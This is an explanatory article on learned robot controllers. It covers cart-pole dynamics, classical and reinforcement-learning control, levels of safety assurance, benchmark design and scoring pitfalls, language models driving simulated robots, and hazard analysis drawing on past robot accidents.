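# Learned robot controllers: testing them on control problems and assuring their safety before they run real machines

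## What a robot control problem is and why learning methods are tested on it

A robot controller is the part of a machine, nearly always software, that reads the sensors and sends commands to the motors many times a second. Engineers have traditionally derived controllers from the physics of the machine, but a learned controller is developed wholly or partly from data or by trial and error. Learning is attractive when the physics is uncertain, as when a drone carries a payload of unknown weight or a legged robot crosses loose ground. It also makes safety harder to establish, because a derived controller often comes with a proof that holds under stated assumptions, while a learned one may have little more than a record of past performance. In their survey *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) want guarantees for both the finished controller and the learning period,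 when a bad command can wreck the hardware.

Control problems are much older than learned controllers. Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991) describe the task in all of them as manipulating the input of a dynamical system so that the system behaves as required.

### The cart-pole

The cart-pole is a cart on a short straight track, with a pole hinged to the top of the cart. The controller pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole up without running the cart off the track. The state consists of four numbers: the cart's position x and velocity ẋ, and the pole's angle from vertical θ and angular velocity θ̇. The command is a single horizontal force F.

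The dynamics say how the state changes. Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021), in *safe-control-gym*, a software suite for comparing controllers, give them for a cart-pole without friction. Write m for the mass of the pole, M for the mass of cart and pole together, l for half the pole's length and g for gravity. Then:

θ̈ = [ g sin θ − (cos θ / M)(F + m l θ̇² sin θ) ] / [ l (4/3 − (m / M) cos² θ) ]

ẍ = [ F + m l (θ̇² sin θ − θ̈ cos θ) ] / M

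The top equation gives the angular acceleration of the pole. The gravity term, g sin θ, is zero when the pole is exactly upright and grows as it leans, which makes it tip faster. The force F has a minus sign because pushing the cart to the right moves the hinge out from under the pole, tipping the pole to the left. The term with θ̇² is the sideways pull of the swinging pole on the cart. The denominator describes the pole's resistance to turning. The 4/3 is for a uniform rod turning about its end, and the subtracted term accounts for the cart's movement under the pole. The lower equation gives the cart's acceleration, which is the sum of F and the forces from the pole's angular velocity and angular acceleration, divided by the total mass.

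*Strategy Learning with Multilayer Connectionist Representations* (Anderson, 1987) uses a 1 kg cart, a 0.1 kg pole one metre long, pushes of 10 newtons and time steps of 0.02 seconds. With these values, a pole that starts at rest one degree off vertical passes twelve degrees in about 0.8 seconds if the cart is not pushed. A steady 10-newton push tips an upright pole past twelve degrees in under 0.2 seconds.

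The machine is also hard to control because a single force must control both the cart and the pole. *Cart-pole system* (2010), a set of lecture notes from UC Santa Barbara, calls such a machine underactuated. Another difficulty is that the cart often has to start by moving away from its destination. To travel right with the pole up, it must first move left so that the pole tips right, then move right to keep the pole from falling.

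Feedback means computing each command from the latest measured state. A sequence of pushes fixed in advance would fail here even if the equations were perfect, since a small error in the angle roughly doubles every 0.17 seconds. The equations also leave out disturbances, which are any influences on the state that the command does not account for, such as a draught or a bump in the track. Other omissions are permanent, such as friction and motor limits. A cart-pendulum model from the University of Siena includes friction at the cart and at the pivot, and its motor accepts commands only between −5 and +5 volts. Brunke and colleagues therefore write the true dynamics as the sum of a nominal model, which the designer works with, and an unknown remainder.

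Constraints are limits that the machine must not break. In Anderson's version the pole must stay within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 metres of the centre of the track. The motor's voltage range is also a constraint, but it limits the command rather than the state.

### The controllers that learning has to beat

A PID (proportional, integral, derivative) controller acts on the error, which is the difference between a measured value and the desired one. Its command is a weighted sum of the present error, the error accumulated so far and the error's rate of change. An engineer tunes the three weights, often by hand, and needs no model of the machine. On the cart-pole, a PID controller that measures only the pole's angle can hold the pole up while the cart drifts to the end of the track, so the cart's position needs its own control loop.

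The linear quadratic regulator, or LQR, does use a model. Near the upright position sin θ is almost θ, cos θ is almost 1 and θ̇² is negligible, so the dynamics collapse to linear ones. With Anderson's numbers the pole's equation becomes roughly θ̈ = 15.8 θ − 1.46 F. The designer then chooses a cost that adds up, over time, the squared deviations of the state and the squared size of the commands, each with a weight. For linear dynamics and a cost of this form, mathematics supplies the best possible controller, and it is simple:

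F = −(k₁x + k₂ẋ + k₃θ + k₄θ̇)

A computer works out the four constants once, before the machine moves. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare use this method to balance the cart-pole when it starts near the upright point. Far from that point the linear model is wrong, so the LQR's guarantee no longer holds. The formula also doesn't account for constraints such as the end of the track.

Model predictive control (MPC) takes constraints into account when choosing commands. At every time step, a computer uses the model to search for the sequence of commands over a short horizon that best meets the control objective while keeping every limit. It applies only the first command, measures the new state and repeats the search. This requires computation at every step, and the results depend on the model. Robust versions leave a margin for model error. In the tube-based MPC that Brunke and colleagues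 describe, the designer works out how far disturbances of a given size could push the real machine from its predicted path, and tightens the constraints by that amount. If the disturbances stay within the assumed size, the real machine satisfies the original constraints. If the designer cautiously assumes very large disturbances, the tightened constraints leave little room to move and performance suffers.

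### What there is to learn

Learning can supply the dynamics model, the policy or a safety certificate, and a claim that a robot "learned to balance" may refer to any of them.

An engineer can learn the dynamics by keeping the nominal model and fitting what it leaves out, such as friction, to data. A classical controller such as MPC still chooses the commands, but with better predictions and a smaller safety margin. Learning the policy means fitting the rule that turns states into commands, often as a neural network, and doesn't require equations of motion. A safety certificate is a mathematical check, usually a function of the state, showing that a given controller will keep the robot within its constraints or make it settle at its target. Engineers can add such a check to a policy trained without regard for constraints, and use it to correct the policy's commands or switch to a backup controller.

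Errors in a model, a policy and a certificate have different consequences. An inaccurate model makes worse predictions, but a robust controller may have been designed to allow for them. A bad policy lets the pole fall. I expect most engineers would agree that an invalid certificate is more dangerous than either, because people who trusted it will have relaxed their other precautions.

Reinforcement learning is the main method for learning a policy. The learner receives a numerical reward after each command and aims to maximize the total over the whole run, so a push that looks harmless but leads to a fall later should score badly. Most methods therefore estimate a value for each state, meaning the total reward to expect from there on, and shift the policy towards commands that lead to states of higher value. Some methods also learn a model of the dynamics and plan with it. Others do without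 one, which is what Sutton and colleagues mean when they call reinforcement learning a direct approach to adaptive optimal control. With or without a model, the learner has to try commands whose results it cannot yet predict, and on a physical robot some of those trials will be unsafe.

### Forty years of balancing poles

Learning programs balanced poles before reinforcement learning took its present form. Widrow and Smith published one in 1964, and Michie and Chambers followed in 1968 with a program called BOXES. Later researchers copied the version in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems* (Barto, Sutton and Anderson, 1983). Its learner received only a signal when the pole fell or the cart hit the end of the track, without any equations or advice. A fall may come hundreds of pushes after the mistake that caused it, so the hard part is identifying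 that mistake.

Their solution used two adaptive elements. One chose the pushes. The other, the critic, learned to predict failure, and so could grade each push at once instead of waiting for the fall. Anderson's 1987 system grades pushes by the same principle:

grade = r + γ · v(new state) − v(old state)

Here r is −1 on failure and 0 otherwise, v is the critic's prediction, and γ, which Anderson set to 0.9, discounts the future. The middle term drops out on failure. A push gets a positive grade and becomes more probable if it moves the system to a state with a better outlook, and it becomes less probable if it worsens the outlook. The same grade corrects the critic, so predictions of failure spread back step by step to earlier states. With this discount, a failure one second away counts for about half a percent as much as an immediate one. Researchers now call the pairing actor-critic,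 as in the title of the team's retrospective, *Looking Back on the Actor-Critic Architecture*.

Experiments over the next few years showed how much the learner needs to be given in advance. In *Training and Tracking in Robotics*, Selfridge, Sutton and Barto ran the 1983 learner in simulation with the state space divided by hand into 162 regions, so it only had to find the right push for each region. It typically needed about 70 trials before it kept the pole up for 10,000 steps, a little over three minutes. Anderson removed the hand-made regions and fed the four state variables to neural networks. Random pushing kept the pole up for about 12 steps per trial, and a one-layer network for about 16. Two-layer networks, which could form useful features of their own, averaged 120,000 steps per trial by the end, after an average of 8,000 failures per run. The two experiments used different success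 criteria, so comparing 70 trials with 8,000 failures is only a rough guide, but much of the gap plausibly reflects the knowledge people had built into the regions.

In 1985, Selfridge and colleagues also changed the machine after training, and found that a policy that had passed its test could fail on a slightly different cart. When they made the pole ten times heavier, the trained learner recovered after 20 further failures on average, compared with 86 for one that started from scratch. The learner had more trouble when they changed the balance of the forces to imitate a tilted track. A policy trained for one tilt worked poorly on the other, and the learner coped with both only after several rounds of retraining.

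The problem is now a standard piece of software. Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* follows the 1983 task, with two possible pushes and the same limits of 12 degrees and 2.4 metres. It gives a reward of 1 for every step and stops at 500 steps, a twentieth of the run that Selfridge and colleagues required. An option named after Sutton and Barto restores the earlier scheme of 0 for each step and −1 for failure. Barto and Sutton received the Turing Award in 2025 for laying the foundations of reinforcement learning (ACM, 2025).

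### Why these problems make good tests

Researchers know the cart-pole's equations but can withhold them from the learner, as Anderson did by treating the cart-pole as a black box. They can then compare the learned controller with what the equations imply. Anderson found that the trained network switched between left and right pushes along a diagonal line in the plane of the pole's angle and angular velocity, much like the best switching rule for the linear model.

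Classical controllers provide a baseline for judging a learning method's scores. Anderson points out that within 12 degrees of vertical, a linear function of the state is enough to choose successful pushes. An LQR calculates such a function from the equations of motion without dropping a pole, so anyone who has those equations gains little from a method that fails thousands of times before reaching the same result. Success on the cart-pole is therefore evidence about the learning method, but only weak evidence that the method can control a machine for which no good classical controller exists.

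Pole-balancing is a demanding test because the pole is unstable. It falls within seconds if the controller does nothing, and mistakes compound. Two-legged walking and aiming a rocket thruster also involve instability, which is why Anderson treats pole-balancing as an example of a wider class. Failure is also easy to measure without human judgment, by checking whether the pole is past 12 degrees. The simulated failures correspond to physical events. Anderson's 8,000 failures took some computer time, but on hardware each would have been a falling pole or a cart striking its end stop, and on a walking robot each would have been a fall.

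### Three levels of safety

Counting failures after a controller has run does not establish how much safety assurance there was beforehand. Brunke and colleagues distinguish three levels of such assurance. They write each constraint as a function c of the state, command and disturbance, where c must not exceed zero. For the end of the track, c is the cart's distance from the centre minus 2.4 metres.

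At Level I the designer encourages the controller to keep the constraint. A common way is to let c exceed zero but penalise the excess. Another is to limit the expected total of c over a run, which allows high values at some moments if lower values at others offset them. Selfridge and colleagues, for example, penalised the learner whenever the pole was within one degree of vertical, using a penalty one tenth the size of the penalty for failure. The share of time the pole spent in that range fell from 22% to 8%. A higher penalty reduced it further, but the penalty for hitting the end stops was then relatively smaller, and the learner failed more often.

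Level II requires the constraint to hold with at least a stated probability p:

Pr(c ≤ 0) ≥ p

The definition applies this to each constraint at each time step, so it helps to check whether a reported figure is per step or per run before trusting it. If p is 99% and violations occur independently from step to step, the chance of completing 500 steps without one is 0.99 to the power 500, or about 0.7%. Real violations tend to cluster, which changes the result, but 99% per step is still a much weaker guarantee than 99% per run.

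At Level III the constraint holds under every disturbance the designer allowed for. For example, a tube-based MPC controller keeps the cart on the track in any gust up to the assumed strength, but this guarantee doesn't cover stronger gusts.

Reinforcement learning that penalises dangerous commands generally reaches Level I. Methods that learn the dynamics inside a classical controller, or that add a certificate to a learned policy, typically reach Level II or III, but they require assumptions about the machine. Designers often mix the levels, with a hard limit on the motor command and a soft one on the state.

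### The braking cart

Working out by hand which cart-pole states are safe is laborious. The arithmetic fits on one line for a simpler machine, the braking cart, which rolls in a straight line towards a wall. Its state is its distance d from the wall and its speed v, which starts at 2 m/s. Its command is the braking u, which can range from zero to a maximum of a = 2 m/s². In its dynamics, d decreases at the rate v, and v decreases at the rate u until the cart stops. The constraint is that the cart must not hit the wall.

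The nominal model describes the cart with good brakes on a dry floor. A wet floor or a worn brake pad is a disturbance, because it makes the cart slow less than commanded. A learned policy for this cart is a rule that computes the command u from d and v. If the reward favours short journeys, training will tend to make the cart start braking closer to the wall.

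## Choosing the test problem and reading its scores

Before trying a new learning method on the machine they care about, engineers usually test it on a simpler stand-in, most often in simulation. The choice of stand-in limits which weaknesses they can find. The braking cart cannot fall over, so a policy that always stops it in time is no evidence that the same method could fly a drone. A benchmark is a stand-in with fixed rules and scoring, which lets different teams compare results. Yuan and colleagues follow an older rule of thumb that a benchmark should be complex enough to expose problems in a controller's design but simple enough for people to understand the comparison.

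### What each machine makes difficult

The cart-pole isolates the difficulty of controlling an unstable system, since a slow or clumsy controller soon lets the pole fall. It is suitable for checking whether a learning method works at all, because decades of earlier results are available for comparison. It is no use for studying contact, since the cart touches only the track and the end stops.

A quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, tests fast nonlinear flight. Yuan and colleagues use two cut-down versions. One only moves up and down, and its dynamics are linear: the upward acceleration is the thrust divided by the mass, minus gravity. The other flies in a vertical plane, with position x, height z and pitch angle θ. Its commands are the thrusts T₁ and T₂ of the two rotor pairs:

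ẍ = sin θ (T₁ + T₂) / m

z̈ = cos θ (T₁ + T₂) / m − g

θ̈ = (T₂ − T₁) d / I

Here m is the mass, d the lever arm of the rotors and I the drone's resistance to pitching. The same thrust must both hold the drone up and move it sideways. At a tilt of 30 degrees, with just the thrust needed to hover, the drone accelerates sideways at 4.9 m/s² and downwards at 1.3 m/s². The controller therefore has to tilt, add thrust and level off again in quick succession. A linear model based on hovering becomes less accurate the harder the drone manoeuvres.

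Walking robots add contacts that come and go. When a foot lands, the ground suddenly pushes back, and the equations that held while the foot was in the air no longer apply. A benchmark can also limit these contacts. One task in *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) penalizes a simulated walker more the farther its foot lands inside a forbidden zone, and another requires a spider-like robot to walk with some of its legs off the ground.

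An arm bolted to a bench cannot fall, and moving it through empty space is routine, but control gets hard when the arm touches something. If it has to press a part into a slot, the part's friction and stiffness, which the designer often doesn't know, matter as much as the arm's own dynamics. An arm that works near people also needs limits on how hard it may press or strike a body. Benchmarks are weak on such limits. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that *Safety-Gymnasium*, their widely used simulated suite, does not fully cover constraints for robots working with people.

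### safe-control-gym

Software for reinforcement learning usually gives the learner a measurement and a reward and keeps the equations hidden. An LQR or MPC controller can't run on those terms. Yuan and colleagues built safe-control-gym so that classical and learned controllers could attempt the same problems. It contains the cart-pole and the two quadrotors, and it sets two tasks. In stabilization the controller holds a fixed state, and in trajectory tracking it follows a moving target along a path such as a circle, a square or a figure of eight. The cost of a run is:

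J = ½ Σ (x − x_ref)ᵀ Q (x − x_ref) + ½ Σ (u − u_ref)ᵀ R (u − u_ref)

In this formula, x is the whole state, u is the command, x_ref and u_ref are their target values, and Q and R are the weights on the state and command errors. An LQR minimizes this kind of cost. The reward for reinforcement learning is the negative of this cost.

The suite supplies the dynamics, the cost function and the constraints as symbolic models, formulas that a program can differentiate or pass to an optimizer. The software checks each constraint at every step, so a user can count violations directly. It can also inject repeatable disturbances. A user can randomize the starting state, the masses and the pole length, add noise or jolts to the commands or the measurements, and apply outside forces such as wind.

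Yuan and colleagues compared an LQR with two common reinforcement learning methods, PPO (proximal policy optimization) and SAC (soft actor-critic), and with GP-MPC, a form of MPC that uses data to correct its own model. They deliberately overestimated the initial parameters of GP-MPC's model by 150%. All the controllers stabilized the cart-pole, so stabilizing it was not enough to distinguish them. GP-MPC ended up moving the cart-pole almost exactly as an LQR with the true parameters did. On the quadrotor, the LQR made fairly large tracking errors because its linear model did not fit the manoeuvres, while PPO and SAC oscillated slowly around the path.

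Before any training, GP-MPC performed as well as PPO and SAC did after about 1,000 seconds of simulated practice. It then reached its best performance with roughly a tenth of their data, or less. PPO and SAC eventually caught up on the cart-pole, and PPO also caught up on the quadrotor.

Yuan and colleagues measured the share of time each controller spent breaking a constraint on the cart-pole. Plain PPO broke constraints less often as it trained, but it never matched GP-MPC or a learned safety filter. PPO with an added layer that corrects unsafe commands eventually reached a similar level, but it needed far more training examples. They also gave the quadrotor a target path that ran outside the constraints. GP-MPC tracked the path less accurately to stay within the constraints, while PPO with the correcting layer struggled to both follow the path and stay within them.

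The robustness tests showed that a controller can cope well with one kind of change and less well with another. One version of PPO trained against an adversary, a second learner that chose harmful disturbances to the commands. It coped well with noisy commands, but less well when the pole's length changed. PPO trained on poles of varying length handled changes of length better than plain PPO. The LQR and GP-MPC seemed less sensitive to wrong parameters than the model-free learners, possibly because even an inexact model carries over to similar machines.

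Yuan and colleagues attribute GP-MPC's saving in data largely to its prior model, which makes the comparison uneven. GP-MPC started with the right equations and only had to correct for a few wrong parameters, while PPO had to learn from experience that pushing the cart to the right tips the pole to the left. The chart of data use shows seconds of practice but leaves out the knowledge that went into the equations. A more even test would let PPO practise first in a simulator built from the same inaccurate model, and then count only the data from the true system. The result is a good reason to use the equations when they are available, but we can learn little from it about a robot on loose gravel, where nobody has equations that good.

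### Safety-Gymnasium and the cost budget

Safety-Gymnasium has more complicated robots and a looser idea of safety. Its simulated machines include wheeled vehicles and four-legged walkers. They reach goals, push boxes, press buttons or run under a speed limit, and they incur a cost for entering a hazard zone or touching a fragile vase. The learner's problem is to maximize the expected total reward while keeping the expected total cost C within a budget b:

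maximize E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ b

Ji and colleagues set the cost budget at 25 per episode (one run of the task), which Brunke and colleagues would call a Level I constraint. The budget applies to the average cost, so a policy that keeps every limit in nine episodes out of ten and incurs a cost of 240 in the tenth would pass with an average of 24.

The library of 16 algorithms includes PPO-Lag, which is PPO with a penalty that rises while costs are over the limit. On six speed-limit tasks, it had 98% lower costs than plain PPO but earned 45% less reward. It stayed within the cost limit on 14 of the 20 navigation tasks, but some of those passes mean little because a robot that does almost nothing rarely incurs costs. On a task where a four-legged robot had to press buttons, PPO-Lag's costs were 3% of the limit, but it earned 1% of plain PPO's reward.

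Averaging over tasks can also hide a failure. Ji and colleagues report that all the safe methods kept their average cost within the allowed amount on the speed-limit tasks. But under one of them, TRPO-Lag, the humanoid incurred 2.4 times the allowed cost, and low costs on other robots brought the average down.

CRAX uses the same budget on eight simulated tasks, each at three levels of difficulty, and runs on graphics processors. Tomilin and colleagues completed an evaluation in two weeks that they estimate would have taken nearly a year on Safety-Gymnasium. PPO-Lag met the budget in 96% of the 24 cases but earned the highest reward of any safe method in only two. P3O earned the highest reward most often, in eight cases, but met the budget in 71%. No single ranking can show which method is the better choice, because that depends on how much reward the user would give up to meet the budget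 more often.

Reward is a poor guide to safety, as one pair of runs on a navigation task shows. Plain PPO reached 33 goals by cutting straight through the hazards, while a safety-aware method went around most of them and reached 31, so PPO would rank slightly higher on reward alone.

### Benchmarks on real machines

Ji and colleagues warn that results from their simulated tasks may not carry over to real applications. Physical tests avoid that problem but have others, mainly cost.

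*Reinforcement Learning for Robust Athletic Intelligence* (Wiebe, Turcato et al., 2025) describes a competition on a real double pendulum with links of 0.2 and 0.3 metres and a half-kilogram weight. The controller has to swing the pendulum up from hanging and hold it upright, mainly using the motor at one of the two joints. The version driven at the second joint is called the acrobot.

Entrants first competed in simulation, where a robustness score averaged the results of six tests. The organizers varied the model's parameters, added noise to the velocity readings and the motor torque, delayed the measurements, pushed the pendulum at random, and slowed the motor's response. For the slow motor they replaced the torque the controller asked for with:

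τ = τ_previous + k (τ_wanted − τ_previous)

The motor reaches the commanded value immediately when k = 1, but closes only a fifth of the remaining gap at each time step when k = 0.2. Many simulators leave out this lag and the measurement delay.

On the simulated acrobot, the best of the four finalists scored 0.66 for performance and 0.75 for robustness. MC-PILCO, a method that learns a model of the dynamics, came last with 0.31 and 0.24. Its team then retrained it on data from the physical pendulum, and the new policy proved very robust to disturbances that weren't disclosed in advance. Because this was a different policy from the one that did badly in simulation, the hardware result supports retraining on real data but doesn't prove that the simulated score was wrong. Each controller also had only ten ten-second trials on the hardware, and even ten trials without a failure can't rule out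 a failure rate of one in four.

Another contest, described in *Learning global control of underactuated systems with Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), was harder because it put the pendulum into random states at random moments of a 60-second run. Classical control did not guarantee a good score. In *Real-Time Model Predictive Control for the Swing-Up Problem* (2025), an MPC controller for the acrobot scored 0.508, with a total uptime of 30.5 seconds. Noise in the motor torque hurt its performance most.

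*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines 42 simulated tasks with 18 physical ones on three kinds of two-armed robot. Each policy gets 180 physical trials, ten per task. *XPolicyLab* (2026), which covers the benchmark's software, reports that policies score low both in simulation and on real robots, and that the two rankings only partly agree. The physical tasks are not copies of the simulated ones, so some of the mismatch may come from the tasks rather than from errors in the simulation. Whatever the cause, a high rank in simulation is not enough to choose a policy for a real robot.

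Several groups are trying to make physical trials cheaper or more varied. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026) runs many low-cost, largely 3D-printable arms in parallel, because with the usual few dozen trials on one robot, an improvement is hard to tell from noise. *RoboColosseum* (2026) links test sites in different places and, in one of its two tracks, gives every policy the same 100 demonstrations per task. *RoboArena* (2025) has evaluators at many sites compare policies in pairs. Their preferences produce a ranking but don't measure how often any policy did something dangerous.

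Automatic scoring saves labour but introduces its own errors. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes a system that uses learned classifiers to judge success once they pass 95% accuracy. If such a classifier misjudged 5% of successes and 5% of failures, a policy that fails in 1% of trials would appear to fail in about 6%, and most of the apparent failures would be classifier errors. The survey also notes that a policy that resets the scene between trials affects the starting states. If it always leaves the object in an easy position, the score will be too high.

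### Language models as robot controllers

Since 2026, general-purpose language models have been competing with specialized robot policies on these benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) tests models on ten household and light industrial tasks. Each model controls a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. A model gets five practice episodes per task and keeps only the notes and code it writes. It then attempts ten new scenes with a different room, lighting and layout.

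The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43. GPT-6.2 Astra's overall score was higher than its success rate, at 71.0, because partly finished tasks earn partial credit. It succeeded in all 40 episodes of playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus, fitting parts on a conveyor and walking, but in only 21 of the other 60. Every model succeeded in every walking episode, while none got any laundry into the washing machine. Across all models, only five dishes in 90 episodes ended up in the dishwasher rack.

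Most of the success criteria describe the state at the end of an episode. The box task, for example, requires the box to rest on the right shelf with the robot's hands away from it. An episode could meet that definition even if the robot struck the shelf hard on the way. The 61% measures ability, so it can't be read as the rate of safe runs, nor can the other 39% be read as the rate of accidents.

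Retries raise a similar problem. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested the previous Astra model on simulated benchmarks with up to ten times the official number of steps. Success on RoboDojo's simulated tasks roughly tripled, to 81.9%, because the model could notice a failed attempt and try again. A physical robot can't retry some failures, such as dropping a glass, and the paper found that extra steps didn't raise success as easily on physical robots because of safety constraints, mechanical limits and the need to act in real time.

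Many simulated scores also leave out the effect of delay, because the simulation pauses while the model computes its next command. The same researchers built a prototype test in which the simulation keeps running, and found that the model's observations could be out of date before its action began. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay published at MIT, lists the delay between commands among the current limitations of language models as robot controllers. A model that took several seconds per command could not balance a cart-pole without a faster low-level controller. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they must control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a pretrained controller. A score therefore measures the model, the low-level controller and the interface together, and the system needs a new test if any of them changes.

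These figures will soon be out of date. According to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), the leading policy succeeded at least 80% of the time on 43% of the tasks in five benchmarks in November 2026, up from 25% three months earlier. But on RoboDojo's physical robots, the top language model fully finished only a tenth of the hardest tasks. Each completed task took around half an hour and cost about $115 in model use.

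### How a good score can be wrong

The same code can produce a much better or worse policy when training starts from a different random seed. Tomilin and colleagues trained each method with 20 seeds and calculated how uncertain the average score would have been with fewer. The margin of error was about 90% of the average with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five, and it shrank only slowly after that. A small margin from a few runs can be luck: on two tasks, three seeds gave a narrower margin than all 20 because the first runs happened to score similarly.

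Tuning can reverse the ranking of methods. On a task where the robot pushes a block, Tomilin and colleagues lowered one setting that limits how far PPO changes its policy in each update. Three methods that had earned rewards between 25 and 34 then earned about 81, which put them ahead of a method that had previously scored higher. If a team tunes its own method carefully and runs the others at their default settings, the differences in its results table mostly reflect how much tuning each method received.

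Scores also depend on how an algorithm is implemented. Ji and colleagues compared their implementation of PPO-Lag with an older one on a task that required steering to a goal. Theirs exceeded the cost budget by 50%, while the older one stayed 23% under it and earned more reward. An algorithm's name in a safety report is therefore not enough to identify what was tested.

Simulator errors are harder to spot, because reinforcement learning will exploit any motion that earns reward, even if it works only because the simulated physics is wrong. If a simulated foot can sink slightly into the floor and be pushed back out, a walking policy may learn to use that push. Deliberate simplifications can have the same effect. In CRAX's pushing task, the block passes freely through hazards and the task penalizes only the robot's own contact with them, so a policy could learn to push the block through an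 obstacle that would stop a real one. Watching the motion and rerunning the policy in a second simulator are easy ways to catch some of these problems.

The effects of delay and wear are easiest to see on the braking cart. Its brakes slow it at 2 m/s², so it needs one metre to stop from 2 m/s. Suppose the policy has learned to start braking 1.05 metres from the wall. In a simulator without delay, the cart stops five centimetres short every time and gets a perfect score. If the real brakes respond a tenth of a second late, the cart travels 20 centimetres before it starts to slow, and hits the wall at about 0.8 m/s. If worn brakes slow it at only 1.6 m/s², it hits the wall at about the same speed even without a delay. More runs in the original simulator would not reveal either problem.

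### What a result must report to count as safety evidence

The University of Toronto thesis *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robotics* uses safe-control-gym and measures safety by constraint satisfaction, robustness and transfer. Benchmark tables usually give too little detail about each of these.

A report should state each constraint's limit in physical units, the number of runs in which the controller violated it, and the size of the worst violation. It should give these numbers beside the task completion rate, so that readers can recognize a robot that stays safe by standing still. If the controller did any of its learning on hardware, the report should also count violations during training.

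A claim that a controller is "robust to noise" means almost nothing without the kind of noise, its size and the point at which the controller began to fail. The adversarially trained PPO shows that a result for one disturbance may not hold for another. Tests should also cover delay, slow motors and worn parts, even if the simulator doesn't include them by default. For transfer, the report should state which results come from hardware, how the hardware differed from the simulation, and how often a person stepped in.

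The report also has to identify the policy that the machine will run. Safety evidence has to come from tests of that policy with its final settings and software, because an average over 20 seeds describes the training method rather than the policy from any one seed. Readers also need to know how many policies the team trained, how it picked this one, what prior model it used, and whether it tuned anything on the scenes later used for scoring.

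An adequate entry for the braking cart might read like this invented example: "The team trained ten policies, chose one by a rule fixed beforehand, and ran it 1,000 times in simulation and 50 times on the real cart. Every run began at 2 m/s, between 1.5 and 3 metres from the wall. The simulated brakes slowed the cart at 1.6 to 2 m/s², with delays of up to 0.1 seconds, and the real cart had new brakes. The cart never touched the wall, and the smallest gap was three centimetres." A reader can see from this entry that nobody has tested the real cart with worn brakes, or any cart at 2.5 m/s.

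## Writing down the hazards and the limits the machine must keep

The invented entry for the braking cart records that the cart never touched the wall, but the cart could still run over someone's foot, trap a person against the wall or throw off its load when it brakes. In tests, a team counts only the failures it thought to write down, so it has to list the hazards before it trains or tests a controller.

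### From hazards to limits

Teams that build machinery usually follow ISO 12100, the international standard on risk assessment. They start by describing the machine's purpose, the space it moves in, the people who come near it and how those people might foreseeably misuse it. Then they list the hazards in every phase of the machine's life, including installation, cleaning and repair. For each hazard they estimate how badly it could hurt someone and how likely that is. The likelihood depends on how often people come within reach, how often the dangerous event happens and whether a person could get out of the way.

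The standard also sets an order for reducing the risks, starting with design changes. If the cart's gearing limits it to 1 m/s instead of 2, it carries a quarter of the energy and needs a quarter of the distance to stop, and no error in training the controller can undo that. Safeguards such as fences, bumpers and safety functions come second. A safety function is something the control system does to protect people, such as braking when someone steps into the cart's path. Warnings and training for people come last, because they only work if people follow them. The team repeats the assessment after each change, since a new fence can create a place where someone could get trapped.

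The risks that design cannot remove have to become constraints, with safety functions to enforce them. For the cart, part of the list might look like this:

| Hazard | Design change | Constraint | Safety function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trapping a person against the wall | A buffer that leaves a body's width of space | Minimum distance, depending on speed | Automatic braking |
| Running over a foot | A skirt close to the floor | Maximum speed near people | Speed monitoring |
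| Throwing off the load | Raised edges on the platform | Maximum braking | Limit on the brake command |

Constraints can conflict. If the load stays on only when the cart brakes at 1.2 m/s² or less, the cart needs 1.7 metres instead of 1 metre to stop from 2 m/s. The team then has to raise the minimum distance or secure the load better.

### What past incidents add to the list

Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford plant in Michigan, is the first person known to have died in a robot accident. On 25 January 1979, the plant's automated storage system had an inventory fault, so Williams climbed into the racks to fetch parts. A one-ton transfer vehicle that was still running crushed him from behind (Posch, 2026, *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*). The manufacturer, Litton, lost a jury trial and later settled without admitting negligence.

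Posch describes two similar deaths. In 1981 Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan, climbed over a safety fence that would have cut the robot's power if he had unhooked it. In 1984 an American die-casting operator crossed a safety rail to clean up scrap metal, and the back end of the robot crushed him. All three men had gone in for tasks outside normal production. A hazard list would miss these deaths if it covered only normal production, or if its writers assumed that nobody would climb the fence.

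A video that spread in May 2025 shows a different kind of hazard. A humanoid robot, apparently a Unitree H1, hangs from a frame in a Chinese factory and starts to flail its arms. According to heise online's *Malfunction*, two engineers dodged the blows and nobody was hurt, and hanging a robot up for tests is common practice. TechSpot reported that the video was undated and the cause unclear. However, an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025) states that the robot "attacked an engineer" and attributes the incident to badly tuned balancing software. In July 2025 another clip showed an H1 thrashing on a crane until the rig fell over, although nobody had independently verified it when Ngo (2025) covered it in *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*.

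New Atlas suggests that a robot tethered at the head may sense a loss of balance and make dramatic corrections. This is unconfirmed but plausible. With no ground under its feet, the robot couldn't right itself, so the controller might keep correcting harder. Every part could then have worked as designed, so a search for broken parts would find nothing.

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson and colleagues at MIT, is a method for finding ways this kind of accident could happen. The analyst names the losses to prevent, draws the control loops (who or what commands what, based on which measurements), and asks when it would be dangerous for a controller to omit a command, give it, time it badly, or stop it too soon or too late. The analyst then looks for causes, such as a controller with a wrong estimate of the machine's state. For the hanging robot, the analysis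 could lead to a rule that balance control stays off unless the feet carry weight.

STPA suits learned controllers because the analyst can study what would happen after a dangerous command without first explaining why the policy would give it. ISO 12100 helps more with choosing remedies, and a team can use both. Neither method can prove that the list of hazards is complete.

Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid robot maker Figure AI, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports. He alleges that the company failed to act on its list of hazards and fired him for raising safety concerns. Figure AI says it dismissed him for poor performance and that his claims are false.

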